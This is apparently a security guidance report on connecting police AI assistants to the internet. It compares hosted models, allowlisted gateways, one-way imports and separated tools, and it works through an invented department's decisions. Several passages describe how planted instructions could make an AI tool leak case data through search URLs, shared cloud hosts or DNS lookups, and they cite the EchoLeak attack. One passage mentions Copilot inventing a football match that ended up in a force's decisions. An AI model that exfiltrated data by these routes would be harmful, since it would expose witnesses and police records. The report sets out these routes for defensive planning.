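If the approved tool is slow or gives poor answers, some officers may paste case material into a public chatbot, so isolation could cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. In Police1, Shane Coleman, a Chicago police veteran who has studied AI in law enforcement, gives plausible motives for officers to do this: heavy paperwork, outdated systems and the hope of working faster.

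The evidence that isolating approved tools often drives officers to public ones is weak. Coleman writes that many officers experiment with public AI tools, but he gives no figures. He also doesn't compare forces that have good approved tools with forces that have bad ones, which would be necessary to show that isolation is the cause.

A few officers could still do a lot of harm. In a force of 1,000, if 2% paste case material into a chatbot once a week, that makes about 1,000 disclosures a year. A security team can get a rough local figure from the force's web proxy, which records visits to chatbot sites from police computers. The proxy doesn't cover officers' own phones, so an anonymous survey would also help.

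Even if the figure is high, the force doesn't have to connect the tool. It could install a better model, add the reference material that officers keep looking for elsewhere, or block public chatbots on police computers. Coleman recommends clear policies and training. A connection helps only if officers are leaving the approved tool because it can't reach the web or a better hosted model.

### Which police work loses most

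Police lose little by working offline when they already hold the evidence, such as when they transcribe a backlog of jail calls, translate messages from a seized phone, search old murder files or prepare a case for the prosecutor. A better model hosted externally might do some of this work more accurately, but officers can check the offline tool's output against the original material. Advice on law and procedure suffers more, though a well-kept local library can make up much of the difference.

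An offline assistant loses the most in work where the evidence is on the internet. It is almost no help to an officer looking for a missing teenager's recent posts, tracing the sites behind a new online fraud or following a chain of companies across several countries. These officers need the web every day, through the assistant or some other way.

The investigator with the case assistant loses only part of what the tool does. The summaries still work, and the investigator can check companies in an ordinary browser. If the assistant would save two minutes per check, keeping it offline loses less than two hours a year for someone who checks one company a week, but an hour a day for a fraud investigator who makes 30 checks a day.

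## Partial connections a force can allow

A force can choose among four arrangements between an offline assistant and one with open internet access, and can combine them. These may be enough for a fraud investigator who loses an hour a day because the assistant is offline.

| Arrangement | What leaves police machines | What comes in | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model in a cloud account the police control | Questions, and the passages sent with them | The model's answers | Long or difficult summaries |
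| Gateway to named addresses | Requests to approved services | Their replies | Frequent checks in a few known sources |
| One-way import | Nothing from the tool | Scheduled copies of reference material | Questions about law, procedure, places and companies |
| Two separate tools | Whatever an officer types into the web tool | Results an officer has checked | Occasional web research |

### A hosted model in a police cloud account

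The College of Policing Assistant (CoPA), developed by the College's Centre for Police Productivity, answers British officers' questions about law and procedure. It runs in a police tenancy on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses a "self-contained" version of OpenAI's technology, according to the College's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*. Officers in Rochdale began using CoPA in July 2025, almost a year before the launch of PoliceAI, a national centre that the College also hosts. PoliceAI now brings together national work on police AI, as the College's *National innovation landscape* (2026) explains.

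An officer's question goes from the police network to the cloud account, where software searches a library of official guidance. OpenAI's model, running on Microsoft's computers, writes an answer from the passages it receives. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) adds that all data stays in the United Kingdom, that every answer links to the policy it came from, and that CoPA gives no answer if the library doesn't contain one.

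With its own account, a force can decide who may sign in, which country holds the data and what the logs record, none of which it can control when an officer uses a free chatbot account. The contract should bar the supplier from keeping police data as well as from training on it, because a supplier could honour a ban on training and still keep copies of every question. The College's description of CoPA covers where the assistant runs but not what Microsoft may keep or train on, so a force that wants a similar tool should ask to see those terms.

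Greater Manchester Police (GMP) prefers Microsoft's Copilot and Azure OpenAI in its AI policy because "all interactions stay within GMP's network". This is true only if the network includes Microsoft's data centres. The force still depends on Microsoft's security and staff, and on the service staying available. If the tool could also open web pages, instructions planted in the text it reads could make it send data out, and a contract would not prevent that.

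CoPA is an easy test of this arrangement because the guidance in its library is hardly secret. Greater Manchester's policy forbids staff to put personal information, or evidence such as a witness statement, into any AI tool, so the trial provides little evidence about how the arrangement would work for case files. In reply to another request in May 2026, Greater Manchester Police said it held no data protection impact assessment for generative AI, no central count of errors and no separate audit of these tools. South Yorkshire's prototype is a closer precedent because it reads case files in a similar Azure account.

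The College of Policing refers forces to the NCSC's cloud security principles when a third party hosts the AI. If the supplier meets those principles and the legal conditions for cloud storage, the hosted AI suits work that a weaker model does badly, such as finding contradictions across thousands of pages.

### A gateway to named addresses

A gateway is a proxy that all the tool's external traffic has to pass through. It fetches a page only if the address is on an approved list, and records every request, including those it refuses. The investigator's assistant could then reach the official company register but not the suspect's own website. Planted text could not make the assistant send a file directly to an attacker's server.

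Data can still leak through an approved site, because every request sends the site some information. When someone searches a website, the web address usually includes the search words. Many sites accept addresses of 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. If planted text makes the tool "search" an approved site for the contents of a witness statement, the site receives the statement.

The harm an approved connection can do depends on who can read the data sent over it. A request to Companies House reaches only Companies House, which has little reason to misuse it. Connecting to a file-sharing or cloud storage company is far more dangerous, because millions of customers have space at the same address. If a force approves that address so it can use its own account, it may also allow data to reach an attacker's account. An approved service may also pass data on, as a Microsoft service did in the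 EchoLeak attack.

Encryption makes such leaks hard to spot. A gateway that doesn't decrypt web traffic can identify the site the tool contacts, but not the page, the account or the text. If it decrypts the traffic, it becomes a store of readable police queries that needs its own protection.

Data can leave even through a request that the gateway blocks. Before a computer opens a site, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can run its name server, so a tool could leak a witness's surname by looking up a made-up site name under that domain that includes the surname. The lookup sends the surname out before the gateway blocks the page. To prevent this, only the gateway should look up site names, and only approved ones.

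The force gets much better protection if the gateway writes the requests itself. To check a company, the assistant might find its eight-digit number in a stored copy of the register and pass only that number to the gateway. The gateway puts the number into a fixed request and returns the company's current status. A manipulated tool could still hide a phone number in two such requests, but it could not send a witness statement this way, and only Companies House would receive the digits.

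The force also has to review the gateway's logs. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension requires custom-built applications that handle criminal justice information (CJI) to log network connections and data exports. Agencies must review these logs weekly, though they may use software to do so. A weekly review limits how long a leak can continue, but it detects the leak only after some data has left.

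A gateway suits a fraud team that consults the same five registers all day, but it works badly for open-ended searches. Even if a search engine's address is approved, the tool could still be unable to open most of the results.

### One-way import

A force can bring in outside material on a schedule while keeping the tool itself offline. An employee downloads the new statutes, maps or company register on a connected computer, checks that they came from the right publisher, scans them for malicious software and copies them into the tool's library.

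The transfer can use a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction, for example from a light at one end to a sensor at the other. Ordinary file transfer is weaker because it can run both ways. Minnesota requires agencies to use SFTP, an encrypted transfer protocol, for all files that enter or leave its criminal justice network. With SFTP, the security team needs other controls to limit transfers to one direction.

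Importing the entire register every month also hides which entry the police are looking for.

CoPA combines import with a hosted model. Greater Manchester's own IT staff fill and regularly update its library, so they control which material the assistant uses, even though the model runs elsewhere. Humberside's chatbot Cecil also answers from official policies, guidance and legislation, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI assistant Cecil could save police 23,000 hours a year, trial finds* (2025).

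The main remaining risk is that the library is out of date. A map may be good enough for a year, while a change in arrest powers matters the day it takes effect, so each source needs its own update schedule. The tool should show the date of its copy with every answer. Imported pages can also contain planted text that distorts an answer, which is unlikely in a statute but quite possible on a website that anyone can edit.

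Staff can import only what they know officers will need, and the library will contain nothing published since the last import.

### Two tools with a person between them

A force can give officers one assistant that searches the web but holds no case data, and another that holds case data but can't reach the web. The investigator reads the case summary, decides what to check and types a question into the web assistant. After opening the source to confirm the answer, the investigator enters the answer in the case file. To steal data, an attacker needs an assistant that has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and neither assistant has all three. A person also sees every question before it goes to the web.

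The two tools should not share a machine without a barrier. Minnesota's rules require agencies to separate internet-facing virtual machines (software computers that share one physical computer) from those that process criminal justice information (CJI), or to put a virtual firewall between them.

The officer's browser can also connect the tools, because a built-in AI feature might read both if they are open in the same browser. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* notes that Microsoft has added Copilot to its Edge browser to summarise pages, and that suppliers' updates can introduce such features overnight. The force should turn these features off, or open the web assistant in a separate browser that has no access to the case file.

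The arrangement also depends on officers keeping case data out of the web tool. Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The police watchdog for England and Wales is investigating a detective's use of Copilot up to June 2026, over an allegation that the detective entered such data anyway (IOPC, 2026). If the allegation is true, the written condition failed to keep case data out. The web tool could refuse any question longer than, say, 200 characters, which would leave room for a company's name but not for a witness statement.

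Errors can also pass from the web tool into the case, and an officer who only rereads the AI's answer before copying it has not checked it. In the West Midlands, a football match that Copilot invented ended up in the force's decision-making. In her speech, *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the policing minister, Jones, blamed insufficient training and safeguards.

The checking and retyping take time, so using two tools suits an officer who needs the web once or twice a week. A gateway to a few registers would be quicker for someone who makes 30 checks a day.

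### South Korea's move from separation to grades

South Korea kept its public institutions' work networks apart from the internet for 19 years. According to SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts*, the National Intelligence Service required this for networks that handled sensitive data, so that an attacker on the internet would have no direct route to them. Financial companies came under a similar rule in 2014, a year after a cyberattack disrupted three major banks. ACCA's *Network Separation in South Korea* (2024) describes that rule as a physical separation of internal and external networks.

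Separation did not keep every attacker out. The National AI Strategy Committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) cites a breach of the state's administrative network, which the interior ministry acknowledged in October 2025. It also reports that recorded cyber incidents rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025. These figures include companies such as the retailer Coupang, and an intruder with a stolen password may get past a network barrier that stops others, so the figures don't show that separation was useless.

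Under the policy, officials couldn't use generative AI on their work computers, yet in 2026 the finance ministry began giving public institutions up to 1.5 bonus points in their management evaluations for using AI. Son, a reporter for the technology news site Digital Today, writes that an institution effectively has to adopt the new framework to earn those points.

Many officials were already using AI. In a spring 2025 survey in the city of Gwangju, 47.7% of respondents said they used generative AI for work, and 63.5% of those users, or about 30% of all respondents, relied on free services, according to Smart City Korea's *Gwangju City, Survey on Employee Generative AI Utilization… 47.7% Job Application Rate* (2025). These users weren't necessarily breaking the rules, since an official could use a free chatbot on a separate internet computer and enter nothing sensitive.

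The National Intelligence Service issued guidelines for the new National Network Security Framework (N2SF) in September 2025. Under the framework, institutions sort their information into three grades, and the grade determines which connections they may allow. The table combines the account in Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) with details from Paek, in *The Evolution of Security*.

| Grade | Information | Connections |
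|---|---|---|
| Confidential or classified (C) | High-security national data | Strict physical isolation, with restricted internet access |
| Sensitive (S) | Ordinary internal administrative data | Private cloud services under verified controls; outside AI through an isolated browser |
| Open (O) | Public information | The fewest restrictions |

The isolated browser runs on a server outside the internal network. When an official opens ChatGPT, the server loads the page and sends back only a picture of the screen. Malicious code on the page therefore stays on the server, and staff can delete the browser afterwards. Softcamp, a company that sells this technology, demonstrated it to Paek.

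The browser protects the official's computer from the website, but whatever the official types still goes to OpenAI. The new rules allow someone on an S-grade network to reach ChatGPT, but that alone doesn't permit them to enter S-grade information. A police force that copied the design would need a separate rule on what officers may type, and preferably a block on pasting.

Korean police could use outside AI through such a browser, but they would first have to grade their data, submit the C and S classifications to the intelligence service and install the controls. Investigators already have their own assistant, KICS-AI, which combines LG's EXAONE model with data from the national criminal justice system. It searches case law and helps draft warrant applications. The police began piloting it in July 2025 and opened it to investigators at stations nationwide that November, according to Financial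 News' *Police Introduce Investigation Support AI Nationwide* (2025).

Some Korean police used hosted models before the reform. The Asia Business Daily's *Daegu Police Agency, First in the Nation to Launch 'Police GPT Website'* describes a site that used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o for work ranging from public complaints to investigation reports. The KICS-AI pilot also began before the September guidelines, so neither tool resulted from N2SF. N2SF gives the police more options, but it is too early to know which they will use.

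Adoption of N2SF was still voluntary when Son wrote in 2026. Institutions lacked money and clear standards, and some found grading their own data a burden. Digital Today reports that the national guidelines that introduced N2SF in May 2026 also call for at least 15% of IT budgets and 10% of IT staff to go to security. A supplier's executive expects more than 80% of data to be open at agencies that serve the public, but a police force would benefit less because very little of a case file is public.

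If someone mistakenly grades an informant's report as open, the lighter controls apply to it automatically. A force that adopts grades should therefore give ungraded files the strictest grade until somebody has reviewed them.

South Korea's financial regulator now treats cybersecurity as a reason to allow external connections. The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) lets more companies test advanced AI models to strengthen their defences.

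### Fewer settings to get wrong

The best argument for full isolation over all of these arrangements is that it leaves fewer settings to get wrong. With a hosted model, the security team has to correctly configure settings such as sign-in rules, storage region, retention terms, logging and administrator rights. A gateway adds a list of addresses and rules for each one. If an arrangement depends on 20 settings and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The tool would probably keep working normally, so nobody would notice the error.

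Settings also change after the team has checked them. A supplier can add a feature, an approved website can start hosting other people's files, and an administrator can open a connection for a repair and forget to close it. An offline tool still needs correct internal permissions, but a mistake in them can't by itself send a case file to another country.

Japan's National Police Agency chose isolation because it holds extremely confidential information and considered generative AI on an externally connected network a serious security risk. Its project report, *クローズド環境下での生成ＡＩのオンプレミス利用環境の構築・運用に係る調査研究事業*, describes how the agency built a closed system on its own premises with recent open-source models. By the agency's own assessment, the project met all its targets.

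Oita Prefectural Police in Japan allows staff to enter information into cloud AI, but in principle only information with the lowest confidentiality grade, according to its guidelines, *生成ＡＩ利用ガイドラインの策定について* (2024). The guidelines also cover AI on standalone computers.

Forces can reduce errors in their settings by sharing the work of maintaining them. In 2025 Britain's Police Digital Service launched a secure Azure-based environment for police, according to Microsoft, which supplies the cloud. If specialists maintain the settings for many forces, a small force doesn't have to get them all right alone. But a mistake in a shared environment could expose every force that uses it.

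Defenders of partial connections reply that officers will get around isolation if they can't work with it. According to Police1's *Generative AI 101 for police leaders*, David Norris, police chief in Menlo Park, California, says his department worried early on about officers "freelancing" with AI to write reports. The department responded with training and began looking into more secure products. In October 2026 the IOPC told British police chiefs that their AI policies should be "designed around operational reality", after forces referred cases of staff who allegedly broke the rules on using AI.

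These cases show that a written ban doesn't stop everyone, but they don't show that isolation caused the misuse. Derbyshire had given its officers a connected tool. If the allegation is true, the detective wanted help with case material, which the force had forbidden in Copilot. An offline case assistant might have met that need. Japan's agency held workshops with staff and revised its prototypes in response, which is a sensible way to make an isolated tool that people will use.

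The reply is much stronger for work that requires the internet. An offline model, however much it improves, cannot help a detective find what a missing teenager posted last night. If the force provides no approved way to search for those posts, the detective may well use a personal phone, and the force can then neither control nor record the search.

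## How to decide on each connection, with a worked example

A security team gets better results by deciding on each connection separately than by deciding whether a whole tool may go online. The investigator's assistant, for example, may need one company register and nothing else on the internet. The team lists the tool's connections, asks the same five questions about each, and refuses, restricts or allows it. It records each decision and the date any permission ends.

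### Listing the connections

An investigator's request usually covers only the connections officers care about, such as web search. The tool may open several others that officers don't see, to check for updates, send the supplier usage reports (counts of what people did with the software) or contact an outside sign-in service. Licence checks are also easy to miss. If the software has to confirm every 30 days that the customer has paid, a team that blocks the check may not notice the problem until the tool stops working on day 31. Some suppliers offer a licence file that works offline, so it's worth asking for one before signing the contract.

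The FBI requires agencies to make a system's developer list the functions, ports (numbered channels for network traffic), protocols and services the system will use. Auditors can't penalise an agency for skipping this until October 2027, but a supplier that can't produce the list now probably doesn't know what its product connects to.

The supplier's list may be incomplete, so the team should also run the tool on a test network, with invented files and a firewall that blocks and logs everything, and add each blocked attempt to the list. The list should include internal connections, such as the one to the records system, because the FBI requires agencies to review these every year and close any they no longer need. For a hosted tool, the list must also cover any system the supplier can connect the data to from its own servers, since that traffic doesn't pass through the police firewall.

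### Five questions about each connection

1. What task needs it? A good answer says who does the task and how often, such as "two fraud detectives check 25 companies a day". If nobody can name a task, the team can refuse at once.
2. What data crosses it, and in which direction? The team should check the traffic in the test, because even a download begins with a request that tells the other side something.
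3. Who controls the far end? This includes anyone who can change its settings and any other customers who share the same address.
4. What is the worst misuse? The team should assume that an attacker, a careless officer or the supplier does the most harmful thing the connection permits.
5. Would a lesser connection do? It might carry less data, reach fewer places or serve fewer officers, or an employee might do the job by hand.

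The fourth question makes refusal more likely, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any connection. To balance this, the team should also write down what would happen if it refused the connection. The College of Policing tells forces to include the cost of not using a tool when they estimate a project's costs. It also suggests responses between accepting a risk and avoiding it, such as monitoring it or getting outside assurance. These suit a connection whose risk is unclear.

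The team should refuse a connection if no task needs it, if a rule forbids it, or if the worst misuse would outweigh the benefit and no narrower version would fix that. If a narrower version is enough for the task, the team should allow only that version. It should allow the connection as requested only if the task needs all of it and the force can accept the worst misuse.

Each permitted connection then needs an owner, a reason, a review date and an end date. The best owner is someone who depends on the connection, such as the head of the fraud unit, because that person will know when it is no longer needed, while the IT employee who set it up may not.

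The owner has to justify the connection again on the review date, and the firewall rule expires automatically on the end date. If everybody forgets the review, the connection stays open unnoticed until the end date, when it closes and users complain the same day. The team should warn the owner a month before the end date so that the connection doesn't close in the middle of an investigation.

### What the FBI requires for exceptions

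Much of this procedure is already in SC-7, the boundary protection control that the FBI took from the standards body NIST. NIST adds optional "enhancements" to the basic control. Enhancement 5 denies connections by default, so every permitted connection is an exception. Enhancement 4 requires an organisation to document each exception, including why it is needed and for how long, to review it, and to remove it when there is no longer an explicit need for it.

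NIST lets each organisation choose how often to review exceptions, as its wording in Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* shows. The FBI requires police to review them every year, after any incident, and after any major change that affects the system. A department would be sensible to count a new model, or a new software tool for an agent, as a major change.

Enhancement 4 covers external telecommunications services, such as the line to an internet provider. It's safer to treat every permitted destination as an exception that needs a duration, because enhancement 5 requires agencies to allow traffic only "by exception". An agency might argue, though, that destinations in its ordinary traffic policy aren't exceptions. The FBI sets no maximum duration, so even ten years is allowed, but one year is a better choice because it matches the FBI's review cycle.

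| SC-7 enhancement | In the FBI's policy? | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3: limit the number of external connections | Yes | Several tools should share one gateway |
| 4: document and review exceptions | Yes | Each permitted connection needs a reason and a duration |
| 5: deny by default | Yes | The firewall blocks every destination that nobody has approved |
| 7: prevent split tunnelling | Yes | A patrol laptop connected to police systems can't use a separate route to the internet at the same time |
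| 8: use authenticated proxies | Yes | Only staff responsible for information security can exempt traffic from the proxy |
| 24: control personal information | Yes | The agency must document exceptions to its rules on processing personal data |
| 10: prevent data from being smuggled out | No | This control doesn't oblige the agency to test for leaks |
| 21: isolate chosen components | No | The agency may isolate the tool but doesn't have to |
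| 28: forbid direct connection to a public network | No | The agency may add this ban itself |

Open Security Architecture's *SC-07 Boundary Protection* lists enhancements 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 as NIST's standard set for systems of moderate sensitivity. The FBI adopts all five, adds the one on personal information, and leaves out the three that come closest to requiring isolation.

These details come from version 6.0 of the policy. The California Department of Justice and the Texas Department of Public Safety list no change to SC-7 in their summaries of version 6.1, but an agency should check the new text before an audit.

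### An invented department with three tools

The Alder Falls Police Department is invented, and so are its test results. Suppose it is in Minnesota, with 120 officers and three IT staff, and wants three AI tools:

- The interview transcription tool turns recordings into text, using an open-weight model on the department's own server.
- The case-file assistant summarises files that contain criminal justice information (CJI). It also runs an open-weight model on the department's server.
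- The open-source research tool searches the web for public information about companies, people and websites. ("Open-source" describes the information here, not the software.) It runs on a separate network and holds no case files.

The security team considers six connections for each tool.

| Connection | Interview transcription | Case-file assistant | Open-source research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Refuse: the local model does the job | Refuse: the local model does almost as well | Allow: the tool holds no case files |
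| Web search | Refuse: no task needs it | Restrict: company numbers only, to one register | Allow: this is what the tool is for |
| Update server | Refuse: staff bring updates in | Refuse: staff bring updates in | Allow: a bad update couldn't reach case files |
| Usage reports | Refuse: no police task needs them | Refuse: staff send checked fault reports | Restrict: error codes, without search terms |
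| Records system | Restrict: it can add transcripts but read nothing | Restrict: read-only, with the officer's own rights | Refuse: it would join case data to the web |
| Outgoing email | Refuse: officers collect the transcripts | Refuse: planted text could send a file out | Restrict: alerts to one police mailbox |

The transcription tool is offline, the assistant's only external connection is the company register lookup, and the research tool is online. The department made these decisions without needing a general policy on whether AI may use the internet.

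### The close calls

**Hosted transcription.** The rules might allow the department to send filmed interviews to a hosted model for transcription. In its guidance on cameras, the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension doesn't count video files as criminal justice information (CJI) and treats any CJI in them as incidental. The team still refuses the connection, because a local model transcribes well enough and a leaked interview could expose a witness.

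**Web search for the assistant.** The two fraud detectives check about 25 companies a day between them. Using the research tool and retyping each answer would take two minutes a check, or about 50 minutes a day. That justifies a gateway that sends only a company's number to the state's business register. Other detectives check about one company a week, so the research tool is good enough for them. The team therefore gives the register lookup only to the fraud unit's accounts.

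**Updates.** Minnesota requires agencies to fix critical flaws within seven days and high-risk ones within 30. If staff bring in updates every Monday, a patch released on Monday afternoon waits until the following Monday, leaving no time to test it. With deliveries on Mondays and Thursdays, the longest wait is four days, which leaves three for testing. If the department can't spare anyone twice a week, it should allow a restricted connection between an internal update server and the supplier, because an unpatched tool could be more dangerous than that connection.

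**Usage reports.** The department could legally let the assistant send some usage reports to its supplier. The FBI lets an agency approve limited uses of metadata from CJI, including diagnostic data and usage statistics, if the service agreement describes the intended use. The team refuses because a fault report may contain the text the model was processing when it failed. Instead, an IT employee removes any case material from the report and sends it manually. Repairs will take longer, but the department accepts the delay because officers can read files themselves for a day or two.

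**Email from the research tool.** An officer looking for a missing teenager wants to know as soon as a new post appears. The tool may therefore send alerts, but only to one police mailbox. Each alert includes the number of the saved search but not the post itself, so text from a stranger's web page doesn't arrive in a message that officers trust.

The team writes a record for each permitted connection. This is the one for the company register:

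| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Connection | Case-file assistant to the state business register, through the gateway |
| Task | Two fraud detectives check about 25 companies a day |
| Data out | One company number per request |
| Data in | The company's name and current status |
| Who controls the far end | The state office that runs the register |
| Worst misuse | Planted text hides a few digits, such as part of a phone number, in a request |
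| Lesser option considered | Use the research tool and retype the answers, which takes 50 minutes a day |
| Owner | Head of the fraud unit |
| Risk accepted by | Deputy chief |
| Start | 1 March 2027 |
| Review | 1 September 2027, and after any incident or major change |
| End | 29 February 2028 |

The example includes the deputy chief because the FBI requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating and to renew that authorisation at least every three years. This official answers for the department's investigations as well as its security. A security officer who decides alone may be blamed for a leak but not for a slow fraud case, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

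### A decision that reverses

The team based its refusal of a hosted model for the case-file assistant on one test. Staff invented 50 case files and planted a contradiction in each. The local model found 46 of the contradictions and the best hosted model found 48. A difference of two could easily be chance, so the hosted model offers too little benefit to justify sending witness statements to a supplier.

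If the local model had found only 27 of the 50 contradictions and everything else had stayed the same, the assistant would miss 23, compared with two for the hosted model. One of those 23 could undermine a suspect's alibi. No lesser option would do this task as well unless the department could find a better local model.

The team should then restrict the connection instead of refusing it. Detectives could use a hosted model to look for contradictions, in a cloud account that meets the state's conditions. The contract would forbid the supplier to keep the text or train on it. Routine summaries would stay on the local model. The permission should end after six months, because a new open-weight model could perform as well as the hosted one, which would reverse the decision again.

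### How approvals go wrong

**The force approves a product and doesn't check its connections.** Mountain View, California, had 30 cameras that read number plates, supplied by Flock Safety. Under the rules the police had agreed with Flock, the police chief or a delegate had to approve every agency that got access, and no agency outside California could have any. According to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned on a "nationwide" search setting without the police's knowledge. Several federal agencies used it between August and November 2024 to access data from the first camera.

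A second setting opened 29 of the 30 cameras to Californian agencies that the police hadn't approved. It had been on since the programme began 17 months earlier, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). The police found it in an audit and turned it off on 5 January 2026.

A hosted AI tool could fail in the same way. The police firewall couldn't have prevented the sharing, because the data was already on Flock's servers and the other agencies reached it there. The settings didn't match the access the police had agreed to. An annual review like the FBI's could have found the statewide setting in August 2025, almost five months sooner, and a check on the first day might have found it at once.

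Flock kept no records for the period of the federal searches, so it can't tell whether they returned any number plates. A force should therefore require its supplier to keep access logs and hand over copies. The city's statement puts all the blame on Flock and gives only one side of the dispute. Flock has assured the city that it has improved its systems and no longer enables sharing outside California.

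The City of Mountain View (2026) announced that its police chief shut the cameras down on 2 February and that the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract. The city had earlier credited the cameras with helping officers investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. Investigators lost a useful tool because nobody had checked its settings. A security team's own approvals have the same weakness if they name a product but no destinations or settings.

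**A force can go wrong by treating a compliance label as proof.** The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension warns that its supplier screening "does not guarantee compliance". The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy Requirements Companion Document* (2024), written for an older version of the policy, shows whether the agency, the supplier or both can technically meet each requirement for each type of cloud service.

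A team can use the current edition as a checklist. For each requirement that falls partly or wholly to the agency, the team should name the employee who does the work. If the file contains the supplier's certificate but nobody can give those names, the team has probably checked only the supplier's share of the requirements.

**A new AI feature arrives in software the force already uses.** In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled the built-in AI features on its members' tablets. Its IT department had found that some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* lists summarising emails as one such task. A police force could have the same problem if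 it approved a laptop or an office program before the supplier added AI to it.

Deny by default stops a new feature from connecting to an address the force hasn't approved, but not from using one it has, such as the supplier's existing cloud service. The only sign may then be a jump in the amount of data going to that address after an update. At Alder Falls, staff can test for this before they install an update on the transcription tool or the assistant. The research tool updates itself, so the team has to look for changes afterwards.

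**Old exceptions accumulate if nobody removes them.** A department that grants ten exceptions a year and removes none has 50 after five years. If each exception expires after a year unless its owner renews it, and owners renew six in ten, the total never passes 25. An exception probably needs removing if its owner has left the department or the connection has had no logged traffic for months. The team should still ask before closing an inactive connection, because some exist only for emergencies.

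**The team refuses without giving reasons.** This is also an error, but it is harder to notice because a refusal doesn't cause a breach. Different IT staff may give different answers to the same request, or officers may stop asking. The team might interpret the drop in requests as a sign that everyone is satisfied, when some officers have found another way to do the work.

### What a good refusal contains

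The European Parliament's message to its members is a fair model. Parliament identified the features, explained that some sent data off the device, and said its IT department was still trying to find out how much data the suppliers received. Members could therefore see which fact might change the decision. Computing describes the measure as temporary.

A police security team should also cite the written rule that forbids the connection, or admit that it is making a judgement. It should list the lesser connections it considered and name the person who can overrule it. Alder Falls might write this to the detective who asked for a hosted model:

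> We have refused the assistant's connection to a hosted model. No federal or state rule forbids the connection, so this is our judgement. The connection would send witness statements to a supplier, and the benefit looks small because in our test the local model found 46 of 50 contradictions and the hosted model found 48. We considered sending only selected passages, but these could still identify witnesses. We will reconsider if you show that the local model does much worse on longer files. The deputy chief can review this decision.

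The detective can now challenge it in several ways. If the test files were much shorter than a real murder file, the detective can ask for a new test with longer ones. The detective can also ask whether software could remove names and addresses before the passages leave the network. A requester can rarely prove that the worst misuse will never happen, but can often suggest a narrower connection that would make it less harmful.

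Evidence about the work helps too. The College of Policing expects an AI project to start from a clear problem, backed by evidence and research with the officers who will use the tool. A detective who has timed every company check for two weeks has a stronger case than one who complains that the assistant is slow.

If the two sides still disagree, the decision should go to the senior official who accepts the risk. That official can overrule the security team's judgement but can't waive a federal or state rule. When the refusal depends on a rule, the department may have misread it, so the requester should ask the department's security officer to send the state agency a written question.

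A deputy chief may not know enough about networks to judge who is right. The FBI requires independent assessors to check an agency's security controls, and suggests that a small organisation can assess itself and have independent experts review the results. Alder Falls could similarly ask a neighbouring department's security officer to review a disputed refusal.

The review needs a deadline because, under deny by default, the connection stays closed until somebody decides, so a slow answer has the same effect as a refusal. In an emergency, the official could open a connection for three days if no rule forbids it. The department would still have to record the need and the duration, and the firewall rule should expire automatically.

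## How to run an offline tool and check that it is offline

VeRA, the platform Bavaria's police use to search several databases at once, is not an AI tool, according to the state government. Two opposition politicians, Adjei and Schulze (2022), asked about machine learning in *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem*. The interior ministry replied that VeRA offers none and does not generate its own conclusions. The reasons for isolating VeRA are that it processes confidential records and that the police rely on an outside company, Palantir, to maintain it. These reasons also apply to AI tools. Opposition questions have also led the ministry to explain publicly how the isolation works.

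### What Bavaria says about VeRA

The State Criminal Police Office runs VeRA in its own data centre. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, concludes in his ministry's press release *Herrmann* (2025) that there is no physical or technical way to reach the platform from outside. He had already promised in February 2023 that VeRA would run only on the police network, with no internet connection, according to Euro Security's *Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann announces*. Palantir also calls a leak "technically ruled out" because the software runs only on police servers, according to Antenne Bayern's *Bayern will Polizeisoftware-Vertrag mit Palantir verlängern*.

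A server with no internet connection keeps out strangers on the internet, but its location doesn't show which other systems it can reach. In 2022 the ministry told Adjei and Schulze that officers would be able to use VeRA to query databases outside the police, such as the national weapons register and the central register of foreign nationals. Officers would start each query by hand, but even a manual query needs a network path.

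If those queries go straight from VeRA to the registers, the platform has restricted connections and is not offline in the sense used here. If they pass through another police system, that system is part of the boundary and needs checking too. Herrmann said in 2025 that VeRA draws only on internal police data, so the ministry may have dropped the plan, or he may have meant only the automatic links. If a supplier makes such a claim, the security team should ask for a diagram of how each query travels.

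### What the code review covered

In 2022 the State Criminal Police Office commissioned Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to check Palantir's software for security flaws and hidden ways for data to leave. Palantir gave the institute the complete source code of the then-current version and access to a development environment. The reviewers examined the code by hand, ran automatic scanners and carried out penetration tests, in which they attacked the system as an intruder would. They also considered how the police would handle updates. They found no function that would let data leave improperly or let anyone in without permission.

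This check was thorough by the standards of commercial software. The Bavarian authorities believed it was the first of its kind, and most forces that buy a closed AI tool will never see its code. Herrmann overstates the result, though, when he says the institute proved that IT security is fully assured. The reviewers found nothing, which is good evidence, but experts can miss a flaw in a large program, and a deliberate backdoor (a hidden way in) can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

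The review also covered source code, but the police install a compiled program, which a computer has translated from that code. Adjei and Schulze asked how anyone would know that the two matched. The ministry left the question to the future reviewers and said they would look into testing the installed software in a laboratory. A more direct method is to compile the reviewed code independently and compare the hash of the result with that of the supplier's program. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's entire contents, so if the hashes match, the programs are the same. This works only if compiling the code twice produces identical files, which suppliers have to plan for.

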